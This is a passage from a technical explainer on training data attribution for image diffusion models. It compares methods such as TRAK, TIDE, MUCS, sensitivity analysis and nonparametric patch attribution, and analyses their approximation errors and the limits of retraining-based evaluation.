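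Checking one image requires less access than checking the whole ranking. With the weights, the random seed and the inverse matrix, an auditor can compute the single-model TRAK score for any candidate image, because the rest of the training set enters the formula only through the matrix. If a developer with public weights also published the matrix, artists could score their own work without seeing anyone else's. They would have to trust that the developer had computed the matrix from the real training set. The developer would also have to confirm that an artist's work was in the training set, because the formula gives scores even to images that were not.

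Repeating the calculation and getting the same scores confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the scores measure influence. Testing that requires retraining the model without the highest-scoring images, and for a large commercial model, probably only the developer has the means to do it. The ranking also depends on the damping and on the function whose gradients are computed, and a developer that pays artists according to the scores has a financial reason to prefer some settings over others. The parties could agree on the method in advance, but someone outside the company would still need access to confirm that the company had used it.

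A court could order such access in a lawsuit. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, to check compliance with the Act and investigate systemic risks, but the Act gives individual artists no right to have a picture attributed.

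## Attribution with fewer gradients or without the weights

Newer methods avoid TRAK's gradient computations to different degrees. TIDE needs training-image gradients only during setup. Mirrored unlearning changes a copy of the model and then scores the training images with forward passes alone. Sensitivity analysis uses the network's predictions without differentiating with respect to the weights, and nonparametric attribution doesn't use the network at all.

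### TID: the change in the learned score

TIDE imitates TID, so its results depend on what TID estimates. The score $s_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. For a network that predicts noise, it equals $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Liu and colleagues define the influence of training image $x_j$ as the average squared change in the score when the model is trained without it:

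$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert s_\theta(\hat x_t,t) - s_{\theta_{-j}}(\hat x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

They call this discrepancy local because it compares the two models only at noisy versions of the generated picture. For a noise-predicting network, it is the same squared distance that DAS estimates, with a different weight for each noise level. The definition also covers newer diffusion models whose networks predict something other than the noise. The experiments use one of these, EDM, whose network predicts the clean image.

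Linearising the network and taking one Newton step turns the definition into a comparison of gradients:

$$\tau_j \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left(g(\hat x_t)^\top G^{-1} g(x_{j,t})\right)^2\right]$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs, and $G$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the training set, which TID approximates with K-FAC. Both images receive the same noise. Using the sum loses information. If removing an image raised one output by 1 and lowered another by 1, the squared change would be 2, but the sum would stay the same and the estimate would be 0. TID also scales the gradients to a common length and drops the weights for the noise levels. The resulting score is useful for ranking images, but it doesn't estimate the size of the discrepancy and, like a DAS score, has no sign.

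### TIDE: learning the ranking in advance

Distillation trains a small, fast network to reproduce the results of a slower method. In TIDE, the small network adds up the activations from the diffusion model's 12 transformer blocks, averages them across image positions with learned weights, and outputs an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The attribution score for two images is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The small network has 3.2 million weights, about 3 per cent as many as the diffusion model, whose own weights stay fixed during distillation.

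Each training step works as follows:

1. Take 128 training images and add the same noise to all of them.
2. Run the diffusion model forward and backward once for each image. The forward pass gives the activations for the embedding, and the backward pass gives the gradients for TID.
3. Treat each image in turn as the query and rank the other 127 by their TID scores.
4. Adjust the small network so that its cosine similarities put the images in the same order.

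Mistakes near the top of the ranking count most. The penalty for putting two images in the wrong order is proportional to the difference in $1/\log_2(1+r)$ between their ranks $r$. The penalty for swapping the first and second images is therefore over a thousand times larger than for swapping the 100th and 101st.

TIDE still needs gradients for every training image, but only before the first query. Estimating the curvature takes one set of backward passes, and distillation takes another pass per image in each of its 50 rounds. For CIFAR-10, distillation takes 2.5 million backward passes, half as many as TRAK needs with 100 timesteps. Distilling the network and embedding the training set took 3.8 hours for CIFAR-10 and 10 hours for MS COCO on one H100.

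After that, a query needs only forward passes and a search for similar embeddings. This takes milliseconds, less time than generating the picture. Storing one embedding for each CIFAR-10 image takes 0.15 gigabytes. Averaging over 32 noise draws, as Liu and colleagues did in their main test, would require 4.9 gigabytes. However, the number of draws affected accuracy less than the random seed did.

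The table shows the results of their removal test, where 0.5 is chance. DINO, like CLIP, is a general-purpose network for comparing images. MUCS is the unlearning method described below.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
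| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The standard errors range from 0.007 to 0.035. TIDE keeps most of TID's accuracy, and its rankings for generated pictures correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89, even though it learned only from training images. But TIDE's lead over DINO on MS COCO is within the margin of error. Each figure averages four measures of how much a picture changed. When CLIP alone measures the change on MS COCO, removing the images most similar by DINO or CLIP has a more detectable effect than removing those chosen by TID.

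TIDE's only source of information about influence is TID, so it measures influence only to the extent that TID does. Each small network also works for only one model and dataset, so a developer who retrains the model has to repeat the distillation. Liu and colleagues say there is no general theory of when activations contain enough information to replace gradients.

### Unlearning the generated picture

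Mirrored unlearning makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then checks for which training images the loss rises. The usual approach removes a training image and checks the effect on the generated picture.

Influence functions give a reason to expect similar answers. If the output function is the denoising loss, the influence of $x_j$ on $\hat x$ is proportional to

$$\nabla\ell(\theta,\hat x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_j).$$

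The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the two images leaves the value unchanged. For small changes, reducing the weight of $x_j$ in training affects the loss on $\hat x$ as much as reducing the weight of $\hat x$ affects the loss on $x_j$. The second calculation is far more convenient, because one altered model gives the change in loss on every training image.

MUCS, which Sony AI introduced in May 2026 in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew*, copies the trained model and fine-tunes the copy to minimise

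$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - 0.2\,\min\left(\ell(\theta,\hat x),\,\ell_{\text{null}}\right).$$

The first term keeps the model good at denoising the training images, and the second makes it worse at denoising the generated picture. The limit $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of an untrained network with random weights, which represents having no information about an image. Fine-tuning stops when the loss on the generated picture reaches 95 per cent of that limit. On MS COCO this took an average of about 109 updates.

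The program then runs the original weights $\theta$ and the altered weights $\theta'$ on each training image with the same 100 noise draws. For each draw it computes the skew, a normalised change in the loss $\ell_{t,\epsilon}$ for that draw, and averages the results:

$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\frac{\ell_{t,\epsilon}(\theta',x_j)-\ell_{t,\epsilon}(\theta,x_j)}{\ell_{t,\epsilon}(\theta',x_j)+\ell_{t,\epsilon}(\theta,x_j)}\right]$$

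The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a skew of 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.09, so images that are always hard to denoise don't dominate the ranking. Replacing the skew with plain subtraction lowered the removal-test score on MS COCO by 5.7 per cent. Using different noise for the two models lowered it by 19 per cent, because the loss depends strongly on the noise drawn.

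MUCS needs neither a curvature matrix nor a separate gradient for each training image. It still needs the weights, because it changes the copy of the model using gradients for the generated picture and for batches of training images. It also needs the training images for fine-tuning and scoring.

The method reuses no computation between queries. Attributing one CIFAR-10 picture took 22.8 minutes on an H100, so a thousand would take almost 16 days. DAS, by contrast, does most of its computation only once.

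The symmetry argument covers only small changes, but MUCS pushes the loss on a picture almost to the level of an untrained network, so the evidence for it comes from removal tests. In its developers' tests, MUCS scored 0.897 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.786 for DAS. The unlearning method from *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* scored only 0.510 to 0.548 across the three datasets. It often chose the same images whatever the query, and between 26 and 40 per cent of its top images for one picture were also top images for another, compared with 2 per cent for random lists. The developers of MUCS tuned it on CIFAR-10 only, which may have hurt its results on the other two datasets.

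MUCS and D-TRAK shared just 36 per cent of their top images on ArtBench-10, although removing either method's top images changed the pictures. A successful removal test therefore doesn't show that a method has found the only influential images.

Distillation can speed up unlearning too. Before TIDE, Wang and colleagues trained an embedding to reproduce the results of an unlearning method and used it to attribute images from Stable Diffusion in a few seconds. Their small network had to learn from a fixed set of examples because each additional training image required its own unlearning run, whereas TID can produce new examples in every batch.

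### Differentiating the score with respect to the data

Influence functions estimate how the data affect the weights and then how the weights affect the output. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, leave out the weights. An ideal network would learn exactly one score function from a given set of training data, whatever its architecture, so they can directly calculate how that function changes with the data.

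Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the training data and $\nu$ the distribution of some images to add, which can be a single image. Give the new images a small share $\eta$ of the total. At noise level $t$, the densities of noisy images mix in the same proportions:

$$\rho_t^\eta(z) = (1-\eta)\,\rho_t(z) + \eta\,\nu_t(z)$$

The score is the gradient of $\log\rho_t^\eta$ with respect to the noisy image $z$. Differentiating $\log\rho_t^\eta(z)$ with respect to $\eta$ at $\eta=0$ gives $\nu_t(z)/\rho_t(z) - 1$, and taking the gradient of that with respect to $z$ gives their main formula:

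$$\left.\frac{d s_t^\eta(z)}{d\eta}\right|_{\eta=0} = \frac{\nu_t(z)}{\rho_t(z)}\,\big[\nabla_z\log\nu_t(z)-\nabla_z\log\rho_t(z)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the direction towards the new images and the model's current direction. The ratio in front makes the effect of adding the images large where their noisy versions are common and small where the model's density is already high. If the existing data are twice as dense around $z$, the same addition has half the effect. The ratio therefore accounts for redundancy, as the inverse curvature matrix does in an influence function. Reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing images.

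To predict how a finished picture would change, the method follows the sampler from the same starting noise. Let $v_t$ be the velocity at which a sampler without fresh noise moves the image, and let $\psi$ be the displacement of the image per unit of $\eta$. It starts at zero and changes according to

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial\eta} + J_z\,\psi.$$

The first term is the new push at this step, from the formula above. The second carries earlier displacements forward using the derivatives $J_z$ of the velocity with respect to the noisy image. The result is a predicted change for every pixel rather than a single score. Computing it takes about as long as generating the picture and estimating its probability.

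These derivatives are with respect to the network's input, not its weights. One can approximate them by giving the network two slightly different noisy images and comparing its predictions. In principle, an interface that returned the predicted noise for any noisy image would therefore be enough for this method, though not for TRAK. The method would not work with an interface that returns only finished pictures. It also needs the images to add or remove, but not the rest of the training set.

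In one experiment, Scarvelis and Solomon trained a model on 10,000 face photographs, then retrained it with 10 per cent of the photographs chosen to match the description "a photo of an old man". The predicted and actual changes in the generated faces had a median correlation of 0.46. In a similar experiment that added printed characters to handwritten digits, the median correlation was 0.31. Fine-tuning the original models on only the new images raised the correlations to 0.66 and 0.51. A simple baseline, which matched generated pictures to images in the new data and predicted that the pictures would move towards those images, did worse in every case.

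These tests added hundreds of images or more at a time and didn't measure the LDS, so they don't show how well the method ranks individual training images. The density ratio is also hard to use in practice. For a face photograph with 12,288 pixel values, the two densities can differ by an enormous factor. The image experiments limited the ratio to between 0.1 and 10, so an image that should have almost no effect could still have a noticeable one.

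The formula is also limited because it leaves out the weights. It treats the added data as if the network could fit them perfectly without changing its predictions elsewhere. A real network uses the same weights for all images, so learning one new portrait can also change how it draws faces that look quite different. Gradient methods try to estimate this effect.

### Comparing patches

Zhao and colleagues go further with Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution (NDA), which replaces the network's score with a calculation from the training images. The method appeared in October 2025, and they presented it at the ICML conference in 2026.

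For a finite training set, the best possible noise prediction has an exact formula. It depends on an average of all the training images, in which image $x_n$ has the weight

$$W_n = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_n\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_m\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}.$$

This is the probability that the noisy picture $x_t$ came from $x_n$, which makes it a natural attribution score. But it's too selective for whole images. Suppose $1-\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and there are two training images. If their squared distances from $x_t$ are 1 and 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the squared distances are 10 and 20, the nearer image gets a weight above 0.9999. A network that followed the formula exactly would only reproduce training images.

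NDA therefore applies the formula to patches, following a theory by Kamb and Ganguli (2024) of how a network that looks at small regions can combine parts of many images. The steps are:

1. Add noise to the generated picture at timesteps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500.
2. Around each pixel, take a square patch between 3 and 21 pixels wide, with larger patches for noisier images.
3. Compare it with every patch in the training set and compute the weights.
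4. For each training image, add up the 100 largest weights, then sum over all pixels and average over the timesteps.

NDA repeats the comparison with patches shrunk to half their size and combines the results. For CIFAR-10, one timestep at full size involves about 52 billion pairs of patches, but GPUs can compare them quickly because the calculation is a convolution. The method can also show which parts of a training image matched the picture.

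The weights add up to 1 across all training patches, so the credit is split between two copies of a painting. Pixel and CLIP similarity don't divide credit this way, since they compare each training image with the query separately. This difference may be one reason NDA does so much better. The table gives the LDS on generated images. CelebA is the set of 5,000 face photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
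|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity (cosine) | 5.44 | 2.61 | 4.38 |
| CLIP similarity (cosine) | 4.01 | 1.69 | 3.03 |
| NDA | 15.91 | 7.41 | 13.92 |
| Dot product of gradients | 2.80 | 0.74 | 3.83 |
| TRAK, 10 timesteps | 5.78 | 2.20 | 7.02 |
| D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | 18.82 | 11.05 | 16.84 |
| D-TRAK, 100 timesteps | 25.67 | 16.11 | 21.47 |
| DAS, 100 timesteps | 30.68 | 23.69 | 30.68 |

### What the gradients add

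Zhao and colleagues conclude that NDA closely matches gradient-based methods. However, their figures for TRAK and D-TRAK on the CIFAR datasets are the ones Zheng and colleagues measured with only 10 timesteps. The last two rows, from experiments by Lin and colleagues, show a much larger gap. NDA's LDS is about half of DAS's on CIFAR-2 and less than a third on CIFAR-10. Gradients therefore improve accuracy considerably when the method uses enough of them and corrects for curvature. Without that correction, the dot product of gradients is less accurate than comparing pixels.

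NDA's results also depended indirectly on trained models. Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes, timesteps and other settings by measuring the LDS on held-out photographs, which requires retrained models. Someone with only the data would have to hope that these settings suited a new dataset.

In a removal test, removing NDA's top 1,000 images changed the generated images slightly more than removing D-TRAK's, as measured by pixel distance. The median distance was 8.43 against 7.68 on CIFAR-2 and 14.38 against 13.18 on CelebA. Measured with CLIP, the change was slightly larger for D-TRAK on both datasets. Pixel distance may favor NDA because NDA also selects images by their pixels.

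NDA can't tell apart two models trained on the same data, because its formula contains nothing about either model. Zhao and colleagues accept this and suggest that the relationship between training images and outputs is mostly the same across models. That is plausible, since separately trained diffusion models turn the same noise into similar pictures. But Zhao and colleagues trained only one type of network on each dataset, so their experiments don't test whether influence is the same across architectures.

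The LDS isn't well suited to finding such differences either. Zhao and colleagues averaged the losses of three models for each subset, which reduces effects specific to one training run. A score that captures only the influence shared across runs can therefore do well on the LDS.

NDA's scores don't reflect differences between models trained on the same images, though these may matter in a dispute over a particular picture. Scarvelis and Solomon cite evidence that diffusion models become more sensitive to their training data as training continues, so a painting might have little influence on an early checkpoint and much more on the final model. NDA would give the painting the same score for the same generated picture from either one. It would also give identical scores for two text-to-image models trained on the same images with different captions.

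Gradient scores change with the weights, but some of that change is noise that makes the predictions worse, since averaging TRAK over several models raises its LDS. A direct test would be to train two different networks on the same images, retrain both on the same random subsets, and check whether each network's gradient scores predict its own losses better than the other network's scores do. If they didn't, gradients would still give more accurate scores than patches, but those scores would contain no information specific to the model that made the picture.

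## Where the estimates are approximate

A TRAK score differs from the true leave-one-out effect for several reasons, and noisy gradients are only one of them. For classifiers and similar models, Tong and colleagues trace the difference through the formula's three approximations:

$$I_{\text{TRAK}} - I_{\text{true}} = (I_{\text{lin}} - I_{\text{true}}) + (I_{\text{ALO}} - I_{\text{lin}}) + (I_{\text{TRAK}} - I_{\text{ALO}})$$

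Here $I_{\text{true}}$ is the change in the output after retraining without one example, and $I_{\text{lin}}$ is the same change in the linearised model. $I_{\text{ALO}}$ estimates that change with the approximate leave-one-out (ALO) formula instead of retraining, and $I_{\text{TRAK}}$ applies the formula to projected gradients.

### The size of each error

The main theorems apply to a model with fewer weights ($d$) than training examples ($n$). They assume that the examples are independent draws and that the labels depend on a true weight vector $\beta^*$, which training tries to recover. They also require the loss to be strongly convex in the model's output, the model to be smooth, and the training loss to curve by a similar amount in every direction.

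Tong and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In the related case, the query is an exact copy of the training example, and in the unrelated case, it is independent of the whole training set. The table gives orders of magnitude and omits constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n$ |
| Linearisation error | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n$ |
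| Error of the leave-one-out formula | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n^{3/2}$ | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after projection to $k$ numbers | $(\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n)\cdot k/d$ | $(\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n)\cdot\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The true weight vector has length $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$, and the inputs are scaled so that the model's outputs stay at an ordinary size. An example's influence on its own copy is about $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$ times its influence on an unrelated query. If the query has a correlation of 0.5 with the example, the influence is about half as large as for a copy.

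The linearisation error can be as large as the influence, so a true influence of 1 could come out as 0.5 or 1.8. More training data doesn't reduce the relative error, because the influence and the error both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. One cause is that linearisation treats each example's gradient as fixed, which drops the network's second derivatives from the curvature, as the Gauss–Newton matrix also does. In a linear model these second derivatives are zero, and the linearisation error is exactly zero.

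Errors of this size can change the order of examples with similar influence, but the strongest influences still stand out. Suppose two related examples have true influences of 10 and 8, and two unrelated ones have 0.3 and 0.2. The estimates might be 7, 12, 0.2 and 0.4. Both pairs are in the wrong order, but the related examples still have much higher estimates than the unrelated ones.

The leave-one-out formula adds much less error. This error is smaller than the influence by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, which is 224 for 50,000 examples. That holds for the full formula, including the denominator that TRAK drops in practice.

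### Simulations and a test on CIFAR-10

Tong and colleagues checked the theory on a three-class classifier with 100 input features and 200 weights, which is small enough to retrain with individual examples left out. The table compares the weakest related influences with the strongest unrelated ones, ignoring signs. A ratio above 1 means that at least 95 per cent of the related scores are larger than 95 per cent of the unrelated ones. The last column is the ratio before projection, 1.49, multiplied by $\sqrt{k/d}$, as the theory suggests.

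| Score | Related, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 | |
| Linearised | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 | |
| Leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 | |
| Projected, $k=150$ | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Projected, $k=100$ | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Projected, $k=50$ | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
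| Projected, $k=20$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Linearisation made the scores 1.6 to 1.8 times too large, but the factor was similar for both groups, so most of the gap between them remained. Projection removed the gap, and the two groups' scores already overlapped at $k=50$, a quarter of the number of weights.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10. To limit the computation needed for retraining, Tong and colleagues reduced each image to 200 random features and trained a linear classifier with 1,800 weights. The classifier labelled only 39 per cent of test images correctly. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images once by true influence and once by estimated influence.

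| Score | Same top image | Average overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 74% | 77% |
| Leave-one-out formula | 75% | 77% |
| Projected, $k=1{,}350$ | 68% | 58% |
| Projected, $k=900$ | 44% | 47% |
| Projected, $k=450$ | 26% | 34% |
| Chance | 1% | 10% |

None of the scores reproduced the exact order of the top ten for any test image. The test is hard because the test images are independent of the training set and most influences are weak. The projected scores still did far better than chance.

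### How projection narrows the gap

The geometric explanation for the factor $\sqrt{k/d}$ is simplest when the curvature is equal in all directions. The score then depends only on the parts of the two gradients that lie in a random $k$-dimensional subspace. On average, a fraction $k/d$ of a gradient's squared length lies there, so an example's score for its own copy shrinks by a factor of $k/d$.

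Projection shortens unrelated gradients in the same way, but it also makes their directions more alike. The typical cosine similarity between random vectors is $1/\sqrt d$ in the full $d$-dimensional space and $1/\sqrt k$ in the $k$-dimensional subspace. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, a related score falls from 1 to 0.01 and an unrelated one from 0.01 to 0.001, which reduces the ratio between them from 100 to 10.

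Projection does roughly preserve inner products, as *Under the Influence* points out, but the error can still be larger than a weak influence.

For the CIFAR-10 diffusion model of Zheng and colleagues, with 35.7 million weights and $k = 32{,}768$, the factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}768}{35{,}700{,}000}} \approx 0.03.$$

A training image with 100 times the influence of an unrelated one would score only about 3 times as high. In Tong and colleagues' terms, $k$ should be much larger than $d/\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$, so here $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ would have to be well above 1,090.

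Averaging over $M$ models with independent projections widens the gap again by a factor of $\sqrt M$, because unrelated scores vary in sign and partly cancel. With eight models, 0.03 becomes about 0.09. Completely undoing the effect of projection would take about 1,090 models.

TRAK introduces another error by averaging the inverse-matrix part and the probability part of the formula separately. Suppose the two parts are 1 and 0.2 for one model, and 3 and 0.8 for another. The average of the products is 1.3, but the product of the averages is 1.0. Adding models doesn't remove this bias, though Tong and colleagues show that it doesn't change the order of magnitude of the gap. The bias disappears when $Q$ is the identity matrix, as it often is for diffusion models.

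### When the weights outnumber the examples

The figure of 0.03 is an extrapolation, because the main theorems assume more examples than weights and this diffusion model has 714 weights per training image. With so many weights, the training loss is nearly flat in most directions, which violates the assumption about curvature. Tong and colleagues outline a version with a ridge term in which the same two shrinkage factors appear, but they don't give a complete theory for this case. A generated picture also fits neither of their extremes, which are a copy of a training image and a picture independent of the training set.

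*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* covers models with more weights than examples, but it compares projected scores with unprojected ones, not with the results of retraining. Without a ridge term, projection can preserve the scores between training examples exactly only if the projection dimension $k$ is at least the number of independent directions among the training gradients, which is at most the number of training examples $n$. A dimension of 32,768 is enough for the 5,000 images of CIFAR-2 but probably not for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. When $k$ is too small, there is no general limit on the relative error.

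With a ridge term $\lambda$, the required $k$ depends on the effective dimension

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda},$$

where the $h_j$ are the curvatures in the different directions. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is much larger than $\lambda$ and hardly at all if it is much smaller. Curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 with $\lambda=1$ give an effective dimension of 1.5 instead of 3.

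The two theories are compatible. Tong and colleagues assume substantial curvature in all $d$ directions, so any $k$ below $d$ loses something. If the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, a much smaller $k$ may be enough.

Even then, the guarantee limits the error relative to the two examples' influences on themselves, so projection can again hide weak influences. If both self-influences are 1 and the permitted error is 0.05, the estimate for a true score of 0.8 will fall between 0.75 and 0.85, but the estimate for a true score of 0.02 could fall anywhere from −0.03 to 0.07.

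Projection causes a further error for new queries. A generated picture's gradient usually has a part that no combination of training gradients can produce. That part doesn't affect the unprojected score, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient. The resulting error, which the paper calls leakage, falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$.

In tests on three small classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples, the projection error began to fall once $k$ reached about $d_\lambda$. To get close to the best LDS, $k$ had to be 10 to 100 times as large. A large $\lambda$ made projection more accurate but could lower the LDS, because it also removed useful information about curvature. Neither theory comes with a test on a diffusion model, so it is unclear how much of the error in published diffusion scores comes from projection.

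### Errors particular to diffusion models

**Sampling.** Attribution programs often estimate the average gradient of the denoising loss from only 10 or 100 samples of timestep and noise. The random error in this estimate falls with the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times the computation. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) reports that better sampling gives more stable influence rankings for the same computation.

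Sampling noise also distorts the curvature matrix, because squared errors can't cancel. Suppose the true gradients have a mean square of 1 in some direction, and each sample adds a random error with a variance of 10. Averaging 10 samples leaves an error variance of 1, which doubles the apparent curvature. With 1,000 samples, the excess is only 1 per cent. This may partly explain why TRAK gains so much from extra timesteps.

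**Loss and likelihood.** Even an exact estimate of the change in the loss wouldn't give the change in the probability of generating the picture. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that one can compute an exact likelihood for some diffusion models, but it describes the generated pictures only if the sampler adds no fresh noise. It also requires continuous pixel values, and its gradient is hard to compute. They therefore use substitutes such as the loss.

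**Unfinished training.** The toy model from the first section, which learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, shows how influence functions go wrong when training stops before the minimum. Two gradient steps of size 0.5 from $\theta=0$ bring the model to 2.25 with all the data and 1.5 without the 6, so the true effect of removing the 6 is −0.75. The influence function, evaluated at 2.25, overestimates the size of this effect, giving $\frac14(2.25-6)\approx-0.94$. After complete training, it gives an underestimate of −0.75, when the true effect is −1.

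Methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn, don't assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, but they have other errors. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), some arise because the formula leaves out part of the training procedure, such as the optimiser. A log of the run can supply the batches and step sizes. Other errors come from first-order approximations, and a small remainder comes from rounding and from graphics cards that don't repeat calculations exactly, a problem that also affects retraining.

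*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* separates the randomness of retraining from the randomness of the attribution method. Averaging repeated attribution runs reduces only the method's randomness. Averaging over trained models estimates a training image's typical influence across random seeds, which may differ from its influence on the model that generated a particular picture.

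The table lists what more computation can do about each error.

| Source of error | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|
| Few timesteps and noise draws | More samples reduce it |
| Random projection | A larger $k$ with suitable damping reduces it, as do repeated projections |
| Different training seeds | More models reduce it if the target is the typical effect |
| Approximate curvature | A more detailed matrix can reduce it, but the evidence is mixed |
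| Leave-one-out formula | Little to gain, since the error is already small |
| Linearisation | None, short of actual retraining |
| Loss in place of likelihood | None |
| Unfinished training | Further training reduces it but changes the model under study |

### Why the effects of removing many images don't add up

Accurate scores for single images can still give a wrong answer for a group. Influence functions assume, as Park and colleagues note, that the effects of single images add up, but the actual effect of retraining without the group may differ from that sum.

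The toy model, fully trained, has $\theta=3$. If the output is its loss on a query whose value is also 3, then $m=\frac12(\theta-3)^2$. The table shows the result of retraining without one or two of the data points.

| Removed | New $\theta$ | Loss on the query | Sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 0.22 | |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.06 | |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.50 | |
| 1 and 2 | 4.50 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
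| 1 and 6 | 2.50 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Removing either 1 or 2 increases $\theta$, so the two removals reinforce each other and the loss rises four times as much as the sum predicts. Removing 1 and removing 6 move $\theta$ in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel. An ordinary influence function would give zero in every row, because the model fits the query exactly and the gradient of the output is zero.

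Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term to the estimate for a group $S$:

$$\frac1N\nabla m^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_m\,u_S,\qquad u_S=\sum_{j\in S}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x_j)$$

$H_m$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The second term contains a product for every pair of examples. At least when the output curves upwards, this product is positive if removing each example moves $\theta$ in a similar direction and negative if the directions are opposed. For the toy model, the estimates are 0.28 for removing examples 1 and 2 and 0.03 for removing examples 1 and 6. Both are a quarter of the true values because the formula still underestimates how far $\theta$ moves, but their order and proportions are right.

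Heo and colleagues tested this on six combinations of datasets and small non-diffusion models by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. The extra term improved the rank correlation with the true effects in every case, by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

The problem also affects people who use influence scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the best individual scores gave an average test result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random selection, probably because many of the chosen examples were redundant. Selecting with the interaction term included gave an average of 66.9.

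Adding up the influence estimates for individual images is least reliable when the images are similar, as one artist's paintings are likely to be. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is instead computed by removing random halves of the training set, which contain both reinforcing and opposing pairs of images. A method can therefore score well on the LDS and still be wrong about the effect of removing all of one artist's work.

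## What retraining tests show, and what changes as datasets grow

The LDS can also hide a serious mistake about a single image. Take a training set of 5,000 images whose effects on a query simply add up. One image has an effect of 10, and each of the others has an effect of 1 or −1. An attribution method gives every image the right score except the most influential one, which gets 0. Across random halves of the data, each image adds to the variation in the output in proportion to the square of its effect. The missed image therefore accounts for 100 parts out of 5,099, and the correlation between the predictions and the outputs is

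$$\sqrt{4{,}999/5{,}099}\approx 0.99.$$

The method has missed the image that mattered most, yet its LDS is almost perfect.

### What a good LDS establishes

A high LDS is evidence that the scores work for large random removals and for the average query. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, for example, averages the LDS over 500 generated pictures, and that average can be high even if the scores for one disputed picture are poor. The LDS also does not measure the size of the effects, and it usually tests predictions of the denoising loss rather than changes in the picture.

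Randomness in retraining limits how high the LDS can go. The limit depends on $\lambda$, the variance of the output between training seeds divided by its variance between subsets, and on $R$, the number of models the benchmark averages per subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* shows that the expected correlation is the true correlation divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would reach only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39. LDS figures from benchmarks with different numbers of models per subset are therefore hard to compare.

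The researchers corrected for this noise by estimating the variance between seeds from as few as two models per subset. This let them reproduce the usual five-model LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. They didn't test the correction on diffusion models.

Testing the scores of single examples takes far more training. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for a language model and a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. The researchers picked 50 sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models each missing one of those sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. With a diffusion model that takes a day to train, the same test would take about seven years on one machine.

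Removal tests need fewer runs and can measure changes in the picture itself. Wang and colleagues measure the rise in loss and the change in the picture separately, so they don't have to use one as a proxy for the other. But these tests remove many images at once. When Zhao and colleagues remove 1,000 images and the picture changes, some of those images must matter together, but most could still be irrelevant.

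### Two identical images

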